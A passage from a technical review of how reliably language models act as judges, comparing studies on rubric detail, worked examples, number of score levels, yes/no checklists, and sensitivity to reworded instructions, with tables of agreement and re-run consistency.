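| Criteria and reference answer | 0.908 | 0.806 | 0.865 | 0.768 |
| Reference answer only | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.725 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.758 | 0.811 | 0.753 |

Removing the criteria did not change alpha on BIGGEN-Bench and lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04 on EvalBiasBench. Removing the reference answer raised alpha slightly in every column. Alpha also depends on how widely the scores spread, so differences this small may not reflect a change in how many scores repeated.

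Agreement with humans changed much more than consistency did. On BIGGEN-Bench, removing both parts cut the correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.49 for GPT-4o and from 0.64 to 0.35 for Llama. With almost no instructions, the judges were nearly as consistent as before, but they applied a standard further from the human one.

The rubric mattered more for consistency when GPT-4o gave a score without explaining it first. In that setting, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.91 to 0.82 on BIGGEN-Bench. On EvalBiasBench, removing the criteria had no effect, but removing the reference answer lowered alpha from 0.86 to 0.65. Writing an explanation first may help the model work out a scoring standard that the prompt leaves out.

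Yamauchi and colleagues also tried describing only scores 1 and 5, which gave about the same alpha and correlation with humans as describing all five. The middle descriptions are usually the hardest to write, and for these two judges they added almost nothing. Judges also respond to the numbers themselves. The 2026 study *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbering of the levels but kept their descriptions, and scores changed by more than re-run noise.

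### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

A longer definition might help only if it clarifies something that judges interpret differently. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with existing human labels: SummEval, which contains summaries; HealthBench, which has yes/no criteria; and USR, which contains chatbot replies rated on six qualities.

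The procedure split each rubric into single clauses, 75 in all, and had the judges apply them to a fifth of the material. It ranked the clauses by how often two judges disagreed. For each quality, Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote up to half of the clauses, and at most five, starting with the most disputed. It received the cases the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. If the judges had unanimously passed some cases and unanimously failed others, the new clause also included examples of each.

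As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from those that the procedure had not selected. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with humans is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. (F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict, and macro F1 averages it over the possible verdicts.)

| Dataset | Agreement | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
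|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval | With experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | With physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | Between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR | With annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Under a standard set in advance, a rise in alpha counted only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only the rise on SummEval qualified (0.069, interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control edits produced no such rise, although they attached examples to more clauses (16 of 23, against 12 of 23 for the targeted edits). Targeting the disputed clauses therefore helped the judges agree with one another.

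Rewriting the disputed clauses did not bring the judges closer to the experts on SummEval, where agreement changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed clauses gave slightly lower agreement with humans than rewriting the others, though none of those differences was statistically clear. Han and Kim have a plausible explanation. If a clause has two readings, the editor has to choose one without knowing which the annotators used. The judges then agree on the editor's reading, which may not match the annotators', so their consensus is a poor guide to whether they are right.

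The null result on HealthBench is weaker evidence because the editor changed only five of its 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the test cases.

Han and Kim also ran each judge three times on a subset of the cases, under both the original and the clarified rubric. This is the second direct test of consistency, and it covers newer models than most studies do. The figures show how often two runs of the same judge gave different scores.

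| Judge | SummEval, original | SummEval, clarified | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, clarified | USR, original | USR, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 11.3% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 11.3% |
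| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 5.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Mean | 10.4% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% |

On average, the clarified rubric changed re-run disagreement by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On SummEval, where the judges' agreement with one another rose most, Opus and Sonnet became less consistent with themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's re-run disagreement halved, the largest change in the table. But the SummEval re-run includes only four news articles under the study's sampling rule, and the paper gives no intervals for these figures, so changes of two or three points may be chance.

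### Longer rubrics compared with human scores

Two studies compared short and long rubrics without repeating any runs. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four judges score 12,100 essays by learners of English. One prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, another a 78-word summary of it, and a third only the instruction to score from 0 to 5. Yoshida measured agreement with expert ratings using weighted kappa.

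The full rubric beat the summary by less than 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and the two did not differ significantly for GPT-4o-mini. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. Most of the value of this rubric was in its first 78 words. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric grew, because the added detail mainly led it to give higher and higher scores.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found that severity changed with newer judges, but in the opposite direction. They tested ten reasoning models: gpt-oss 120b, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. In one task, each judge decided whether a proposed answer to each of 600 difficult questions was right, with the correct answer provided. The shortest prompt gave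 a minimal instruction, and the longest added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

Accuracy barely changed, measured against a reference that was mostly the judges' own consensus, with people settling the disputed items. The type of error did change. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. The average judge made about 21 errors in 600, so the change amounts to roughly six verdicts. The long prompt's content probably explains the change better than its length. It set a stricter test by telling judges to check the reasoning behind an answer and to fail the whole answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible.

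Changing the level of detail switched 2.5% of verdicts on average, and 17.5% on the 47 most ambiguous items. Changing the reasoning effort from medium to low switched 2.0% on average and 13.5% on the ambiguous items, without affecting accuracy or the type of error. Much of the switching under different prompts may therefore be run-to-run noise.

These rates also limit how large that noise can be because, as with swapped answers, disagreement between two settings can't be lower than the average re-run disagreement. Two identical runs of these judges should therefore disagree on at most about 2% of items. That is good test-retest consistency for ten recent models, but the judges were given the correct answer, which makes most cases easy.

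More detail did help on a more subjective task, rating how toxic sentences were. The same judges' average distance from the human mean fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompts to 0.50 with the longest, on a seven-point scale. For ratings of positive or negative sentiment, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The long prompts combined definitions, score descriptions and examples, so the gain could have come from any of them.

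### Worked examples

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of examples. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored student essays and checked whether chatbot replies followed instructions. The researchers compared scoring all criteria in one call, scoring each criterion in a separate call, and scoring each separately with background information and three examples (one high, one medium and one low). They measured agreement with human rankings using Kendall's tau.

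On one set of argumentative essays, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement on word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. On the other essay sets, the effect on Llama was mostly small. When the judges checked instructions, the examples made little difference for either one, possibly because the examples came from other tasks with different questions.

More examples did not always raise agreement. Cutting the essay rubrics' original 10 to 18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the argumentative essays from 0.44 to 0.39 but raised it from 0.63 to 0.64 on another set. The study also concludes that complex rubrics reduce agreement with humans. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared essay sets whose rubrics differed in complexity rather than simplifying one rubric and keeping everything else the same.

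Huynh and colleagues report that examples and context also improved "self-agreement" on essays, meaning the agreement between one judge's overall score and its separate scores under a different rubric. The judge therefore ranked essays more similarly under the two rubrics, but this result can't show test-retest consistency, which is whether either score would repeat.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter examples. Its benchmark has 2,593 expert-written criteria for long research reports, and some criteria name a few acceptable items in brackets. Including these items raised agreement with humans by 1 to 4 points of macro F1. Having a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points.

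That drop is surprisingly large, and it leaves the two-way verdicts at 0.51 to 0.56, close to what guessing would give if both labels were equally common. It probably happened because the expansion changed what the criteria required, while the human labels were still based on the original questions. Han and Kim instructed a model to rewrite the rubrics without adding new requirements, and agreement with humans hardly changed.

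### Fewer score levels

Sharma and colleagues also compared two possible verdicts per criterion with three. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, their macro F1 against human labels was between 0.53 and 0.57. With two possible verdicts, it was between 0.72 and 0.76. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the verdicts more informative.

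The researchers, though, got the two-class results by taking the three-way verdicts and counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", without asking the judges a yes/no question. If a person chose "partially satisfied" and the judge chose "not satisfied", the judge's verdict counted as an error before the merge and as agreement after it. Merging classes can remove disagreements but can't create new ones.

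For example, suppose humans give each of the three labels to 30 different criteria. For each label, the judge agrees with the humans on 18 criteria and splits the other 12 equally between the two wrong labels. Macro F1 is then 0.60. Merging "partially" and "not" raises macro F1 for the same verdicts to 0.70.

Guessing also scores higher with fewer classes. If the three labels are equally common, random guesses get a macro F1 of 0.33, and merging "partially" and "not" raises this to 0.50. In the example, the judge is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score both before and after the merge. Under the same assumption, the real judges rise from about 32% to 46% of the way. Some of the gain may therefore be real, or at least reflect especially frequent disagreement between people and judges about "partially" and "not", but most of the 20 points comes from the change of measure. Testing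 whether two levels work better would require asking the judge for a two-way verdict.

The same merging would also make a judge look more consistent across runs without making it any less noisy.

Other evidence favours more levels. In the rating tasks of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges that used scales from 0 to 1 (with decimals) or 0 to 100 came closer to the human mean than judges that used seven whole numbers, with an average error of 0.44 points compared with 0.55. Some of this difference is due to rounding, since the average of 10 or 15 human ratings is rarely a whole number. The numbers on the scale also mattered. A scale from −3 to 3 has as many levels as one from 1 to 7, but judges that used it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral".

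None of these experiments tests whether a judge repeats its verdicts more often when the scale has fewer levels. In Han and Kim's re-runs, disagreement averaged 3.3% on HealthBench's yes/no verdicts and 10.4% on SummEval's five-point scores. This hints that fewer levels help, but the tasks are so different that the number of levels may not be the cause.

### Splitting one judgment into yes/no items

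Splitting a judgment into items raises consistency by some measures and lowers it by others. If the verdict on each of n items repeats with probability r, independently of the others, all n verdicts repeat with probability rⁿ. When r is 98%, that probability is 82% for ten items, as already mentioned, and 59% for 26 items, which is about the average number per task in *ResearchRubrics*.

The average of the items varies less across runs than any single item does. An item that gets the same verdict in two runs 98% of the time departs from its usual verdict in about 1% of runs. If a pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, that item's standard deviation across runs is 10 points. The average of ten such items has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √10, or 3.2 points.

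If the checklist ends in a single pass or fail, the rule for combining the items matters too.

| Final result for ten items | Usual item verdicts | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of item verdicts | Any | 82% |
| Pass only if all ten items pass | All ten pass | 83% |
| Pass if at least seven items pass | Exactly seven pass | 88% |
| Pass if at least seven items pass | All ten pass | >99.9% |

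If a rule requires every item to pass, a single slip can fail good work. With a lower pass mark, a slip can instead change the verdict on work that scores close to that mark.

All of this assumes the items vary independently. If one misreading changed all ten at once, the full list would repeat 98% of the time, but the average would be no steadier than a single item. Real checklists probably fall between these two cases.

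Shergadwala reports the largest set of repeated yes/no verdicts. Four judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) checked 320 texts written for two simulated staff tools, one for performance reviews and one for career statements. Each judge checked every text 90 times at temperature 0. Average agreement ranged from 99.3% to 99.99%, depending on the tool and on whether the questions were factual or about style.

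The study had no version with a single overall judgment or a 1-to-5 score, so it can't show that yes/no items caused this stability. Temperature 0 and easy cases could explain much of it, since the earlier comparison of twelve judges at temperature 0 also found high agreement.

The judges' reasons were far less stable. Shergadwala wrote a program that extracted the number, quotation or statement each explanation relied on, then grouped the nearly identical ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group.

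| Item | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement meets its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| Career statement names at least two listed skills | 92% |
| Review includes at least two project examples | 96% |

A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, but the text passes a 200-word limit both times. Under the margin model, the verdict on a text close to 200 words would be much more likely to change between runs. Shergadwala calls the combination of stable verdicts and shifting reasons a "stability trap" and recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can count.

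The low figures for style are less worrying. A judge that quotes "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may have found two valid examples of action-oriented language. The grouping also had to be strict enough to separate 155 from 156, so it may have counted two wordings of the same reason as separate reasons.

The wording of the items may also matter. In the 2026 study *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, GPT-5 checked proposed code changes against yes/no items five times each. Its verdicts varied on 2 of the 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 of the 100 written by Qwen3-32B. On average, two runs disagreed on about 1% of Sonnet's items and 4–5% of Qwen's, but with so few unstable items, this difference could be chance. The paper attributes the consistency to its instruction to make every item self-contained and limited to one point, but it didn't test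 items written without that instruction.

A rubric item can get the same verdict on every run and still be judged wrongly. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply fails if it asks the user for more information. In a trial run by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply broke this rule, then recorded the criterion as "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply. Phrasing the item so that "yes" means "good" would probably prevent this error, which repeated runs alone might never reveal.

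Agreement with humans can depend heavily on whether the judge sees the checklist items together or separately. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tau was 0.17 when all the yes/no questions about a reply went into one call, and 0.46 when each question had its own call. Llama's rose from 0.17 to 0.45. In a single call, both judges strongly favoured "yes". Even with separate calls, the checklist didn't beat a single overall score, which reached 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Llama. The researchers suspect this is because the checklist counts every question equally, whereas a person would give more weight to the important ones.

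*RubricEval* (2026) likewise found that judging one item at a time was more accurate than judging a whole checklist, and that combining this with explicit reasoning reduced differences between judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judging items in batches as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Separate calls should also make the items' errors more independent, which would make the average more consistent, but none of these three studies re-ran the judge to measure this.

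### Does detail help smaller judges more?

A small judge might need more guidance, or it might fail to follow a long list of instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both prompt detail and model size, using larger and smaller models from three families. The models rated chatbot conversations at temperature 0 with the original prompt, a more detailed prompt, and a detailed prompt with an instruction to give reasoning.

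They measured stability under trivial edits to the prompt (typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms). For each version of a prompt, a statistical model estimated how much quality varied among conversations that received the same score. C_V measures how much that estimate differed between versions, so a lower value means greater stability. It doesn't count changed verdicts. These figures are averages over the five qualities the judges rated.

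| Judge | C_V, detailed prompt | C_V, detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (larger) | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout (smaller) | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Adding detail alone usually made verdicts more consistent. C_V fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.16 for Maverick, but only from 0.29 to 0.28 for Scout. Also asking for reasoning made all three larger models more consistent, but made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B less so. This suggests that larger judges make better use of detailed instructions. The pattern needs to be repeated on other data, because each judge was tested on only five qualities and the results varied widely between them.

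Choi and colleagues also tried scales with more levels. A measure of how precisely the scores identify quality rose from 0.57–0.87 with three levels to 0.90–0.95 with five, and seven levels brought no consistent further gain. This precision can rise even if exact scores repeat less often, because each score on a finer scale carries more information.

The evidence on agreement with humans is older and mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2024) varied the prompt from 45 to 301 tokens and found that GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people about equally well at every length. It suggests that weaker judges may be unable to follow many instructions at once. But when Yamauchi and colleagues removed the guidance, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with humans fell more than GPT-4o's. *RubricRAG* (2026) tests judges of several sizes at each of four levels of rubric detail, but it measures how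 often the judge prefers the better response.

Larger models do not necessarily read score descriptions more accurately either. In the reversed-numbering test in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did worse than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of five benchmarks.

The three Claude judges provide the only repeated runs that compare rubrics across one company's range of models. On SummEval, clarifying the rubric increased re-run disagreement by about 3 points for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and reduced it by 1 point for Haiku 4.5. On USR, disagreement fell for Opus and Sonnet and rose for Haiku, in each case by less than 1 point. Even a consistent pattern would not have isolated the effect of size, because Haiku ran at temperature 0 without reasoning, while Opus could reason before it answered.

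## Experiments that reword the instructions

Instructions for a judge can be worded in many equally good ways. A paraphrase test measures how much the choice of wording matters. It changes the wording or layout of the rubric, keeps its meaning and the case fixed, and counts how many verdicts change. That count is informative only when compared with how many verdicts change when the judge repeats the same case with identical instructions.

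### Separating wording from noise

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues show judges each item twice under each of two wordings. They measure how much rewording lowers agreement by subtracting the agreement between wordings from the agreement between runs with the same wording.

The earlier formula for swapped answers also works here, for any number of possible verdicts. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, then

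disagreement between wordings = average disagreement on identical re-runs + ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

A study that doesn't re-run the same wording measures only how often verdicts differ between wordings, so it attributes all of the judge's noise to the wording. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on four items in five and chooses between two verdicts at random on the fifth. Even if a rewording has no effect on the judge, 10% of its verdicts will differ on average.

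In JudgeSense, three Qwen3 judges scored the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. Their results show how much the baseline matters.

| Judge | Agreement between wordings | Agreement on identical re-runs | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0% | 72.8% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57.6% | 78.0% | 20.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.4% | 97.6% | 27.2 points |

Larger judges appear less sensitive to wording in the first column but more sensitive in the last. Neither conclusion is safe, because noise also shrinks the effect that the subtraction is meant to isolate. Suppose a rewording moves a one-token judge from a margin of 1 for a pass to a margin of 1 for a fail. At temperature 0, the verdict always changes, so the rewording lowers agreement by 100 points. At temperature 1, the chance of a pass falls from 73% to 27%, which lowers agreement by only 21 points.

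JudgeSense guards against this problem with a 90% cutoff for re-run agreement, which excludes the two smaller Qwen3 judges here. Noise also hid part of the effect of rewording when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent harness. Its re-run agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

Temperature alone can cause as much disagreement as rewording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two runs. Five runs with the same wording had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature close to 0 and 0.39 at 0.7. Five different wordings at a temperature close to 0 averaged 0.40. A study that compared wordings at 0.7 could therefore find low agreement even if the wording had no effect.

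This also weakens Yagubyan's finding that an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, since two sets of 20 runs on an evenly split question will often have different majorities even with the same template.

### What rewording costs

Averaged over the judges with interpretable results, rewording had some cost on all four JudgeSense tasks.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average cost of rewording |
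|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two chatbot responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. When the analysis accounts for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceed that threshold.

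Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points. Most of the changed scores had moved by a single point. The two-way tasks may have the opposite problem of missing large shifts, because a judge's confidence in a "yes" can fall sharply without changing the answer.

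Subasic and colleagues report larger effects. They tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B with an original prompt and four rewordings across 12 datasets. Average kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer was grounded in its source, but 0.26 for judging the quality of a chatbot's reply. The overall kappa is 0.24 in the paper's text but averages 0.40 in its table, both far below the 0.89 for identical runs. Ten human annotators who worked from the same rewordings reached 0.80.

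Kappa may understate agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they may be on whether a reply is understandable. The paper also concludes that newer models have the same problem, but its evidence is a comparison of GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's, which measures agreement between two judges, not how stable either one is when the wording changes.

### A model from educational testing

Choi and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here each case plays the part of a student, and each version of the prompt plays the part of a question. Their graded response model gives the probability that prompt version p gives case j a score of at least k:

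P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

θⱼ is the quality of the case, which stays the same across versions. βₚₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes likelier than not, and αₚ is how sharply that version separates good cases from bad ones. For example, with a quality of 1, an α of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4, the case has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a rewording raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

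Seven judges scored texts and images with the original prompt and three lightly edited versions (typing errors, line breaks or synonyms). The first stage of the analysis looks at the judge's internal consistency. It uses C_V, the measure of stability across versions from the rubric experiments, and marginal reliability:

ρ = variance of the quality estimates ÷ (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

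Choi and colleagues consider a judge acceptable if C_V is at most 0.10 and ρ is at least 0.70. None of the seven judges met both conditions on every criterion. C_V was usually below 0.30 for text but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for images.

θ does not fully separate quality from the judge's behaviour. It comes entirely from the judge's own scores, so it includes any steady bias, just as the "true score" does in classical test theory. C_V also misses changes in severity. If a rewording took exactly one point off every score, the same cases would still be grouped together and C_V would be 0. Without identical re-runs, nobody can tell how much of C_V is ordinary noise.

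The second stage compares judges with humans. In nearly every test, the gap in estimated quality between the cases with the highest and lowest scores was wider for the judge than for humans, up to 4.4 times as wide. Larger models were no closer to humans on this measure. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones. This distance depended more on the task than on the judge. Because it compares only the overall distributions, a judge that assigned the right set of estimates to the wrong cases would still get a perfect 0.

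Ordinary correlations with human scores, which are more informative here, were 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, even though ρ for images was between 0.80 and 0.96. The image judges were reliable, but they apparently measured something different from what the human raters did.

### Prompts that change the standard

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no rubric checks with human labels. Of these, 1,615 concern long research reports and 843 concern records of AI agents working on code, which average about 49,000 tokens. Six judges evaluated a fifth of the benchmark using the default prompt, a "flexible" prompt that accepted equivalent wording, and a "strict" prompt that required explicit and complete compliance.

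The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in points, relative to the default prompt. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on fails. The judges are listed from strongest to weakest on the full coding benchmark.

| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
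| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-oss 120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but its results only weakly support this as a general rule. On coding, the two weakest judges gained the most from the strict prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest, lost 9.2 points. The average change on coding, ignoring direction, was 4.9 points for the three stronger judges and about 6 for the three weaker ones. On research, the three judges ranked stronger for that task changed slightly more than the other three (2.1 points against 1.7).

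The large changes on coding are much larger than run-to-run noise, since the standard deviation of repeated coding scores was between 0.25 and 1.08 points. They may still come from only a few verdicts. Only 145 of the 843 coding checks have a "fail" label, so a fifth of the checks should include about 29 with that label, and those 29 determine half of the score.

The bigger problem is that the "strict" and "flexible" prompts set different standards. The strict prompt tells the judge to fail work if its compliance is implicit, ambiguous or partial, which should help a judge that is too lenient and hurt one that is already demanding. The flexible prompt comes closest to a true paraphrase on research reports, because the default prompt there already accepts equivalent wording. With that prompt, accuracy moved by at most 2.5 points. More verdicts may have changed than this figure suggests, since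 new errors and new corrections cancel out.

Voting changed coding accuracy less than the choice of prompt did. Using the majority of nine votes instead of a single vote changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +4.0 points. GPT-oss 120B was the only judge that lost accuracy. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding checks, and voting made a wrong verdict on those checks more likely.

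*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* used a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria, and one that added worked examples. It left the effect of rewording to future work, but re-run agreement differed by no more than 0.37 percentage points between the three prompts, so the choice among them hardly affected repeatability. Smaller judges were more consistent, which the paper attributes to simpler models producing less varied output, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The trend also applies only to the twelve judges that remained after the study dropped most of the smallest models for poor formatting or accuracy.

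### Does size help more here than on re-runs?

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from Qwen3 that parameter count doesn't predict paraphrase stability within a family. Other pairs of related models in their data suggest the opposite. The figures here show the loss in consistency from rewording, in percentage points, with the smaller or cheaper judge first. A dash means that at least one judge's verdicts were too few or too noisy.

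| Judges | Factual accuracy | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4 → 4.8 | 33.2 → 22.0 | 7.2 → 4.6 | 5.8 → 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 10.2 → 8.0 | 33.0 → 22.2 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 13.1 → 5.8 |
| Mistral Small → Medium | 11.4 → 9.2 | 12.6 → 8.6 | 11.4 → 6.0 | 10.0 → 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 4.4 → 3.0 | 20.6 → 18.0 | 5.8 → 3.6 | — |
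| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 4.2 → 4.4 | — | 0.4 → 3.6 | 5.0 → 2.7 |

In the first four rows, the larger judge was more stable in all 15 comparisons. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, especially for Claude. Opus also ran at its default temperature, while the others ran at 0. A sixth pair, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, differed by less than 2 points on the two tasks where both had interpretable results. Still, the evidence here that size helps is stronger than the evidence from Qwen3 that it doesn't.

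Re-run consistency in the same data follows size a little less closely. The larger judge gave the same verdict more often in the Llama 4, Mistral and Qwen3 pairs, but results were mixed for the Llama 3 and Claude pairs. The Qwen3 gain may come from the setup. Qwen3 8B repeated 82.7% of its preference verdicts here, compared with the 99.2% that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench. Part of the gap arises because JudgeSense counts unreadable replies as disagreements, and these made up 11% of Qwen3 8B's output on this task.

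In Choi and colleagues' table, larger models were not consistently more robust to prompt edits on text, although the paper says they were. Qwen3-235B had a lower C_V than Qwen3-30B on 7 of 14 text criteria, and Llama 4 Maverick had a lower C_V than Scout on 9 of 14, which is about what chance would produce.

A newer release can make a bigger difference than a larger model. When the instructions were reworded, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29.8 points on coherence and 10.0 on factual accuracy, compared with 6.2 and 1.6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer model's re-run agreement on coherence was only just above the 90% cutoff, so it may be more sensitive to rewording there than the results show. Its re-run agreement on factual accuracy was 99.2%, so noise can't explain the improvement there.

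### Did the rewordings keep the meaning?

Some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning of the instructions. The synonym version of one of Choi and colleagues' prompts replaced "consistent" with "coherent" and "sophisticated" with "complex", although coherence and complexity were two of the qualities that the judge had to score. Their prompt for summaries, as printed, gives the scale as 1 to 3 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, so a trivial edit could change which scale the judge uses.

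Subasic and colleagues checked their rewordings more thoroughly. Human raters scored how well pairs of prompts matched in the evaluation they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100, so the prompts may still have differed in meaning. One prompt asks whether a reply is understandable, and a rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but intelligible reply could pass the first test and fail the second. The human annotators agreed closely, which suggests that they mostly ignored such differences, so the judges may have followed the instructions more literally.

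The JudgeSense wordings seem the most likely to be equivalent. For example, one asks the judge to rate a text's coherence, and another asks how coherent the text is. Automatic checks confirmed that both wordings offer the same answers and that "yes" never switches meaning, but nobody independently judged whether the wordings were equivalent. The meaning of "yes" did switch in an earlier version of the benchmark, which included a question about whether a response contained errors. "No" then meant that the response was accurate, so judges that answered both versions correctly counted as inconsistent.

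These prompts are also only a sentence or two long, and they don't describe what separates a 3 from a 4. Wording might affect the scores less with a fuller rubric. Choi and colleagues found a lower C_V with detailed prompts, which is some evidence for this.

High paraphrase stability can also mean that a judge's verdicts depend little on its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama models, using Mistral-7B to rewrite each rubric criterion to require the opposite. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed every verdict, but the judge being tested did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma replies and 32.2% of the Llama replies. A judge that keeps its verdict when the rubric is reversed will also tend to keep it under a harmless paraphrase, which a paraphrase test would count as stability.

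## Audits of judges in use

Most people who use a language model as a judge access it through a company's API, so they can't choose the hardware or stop the company from updating the system. Many also run the judge through evaluation software that someone else wrote, with settings they may never have checked.

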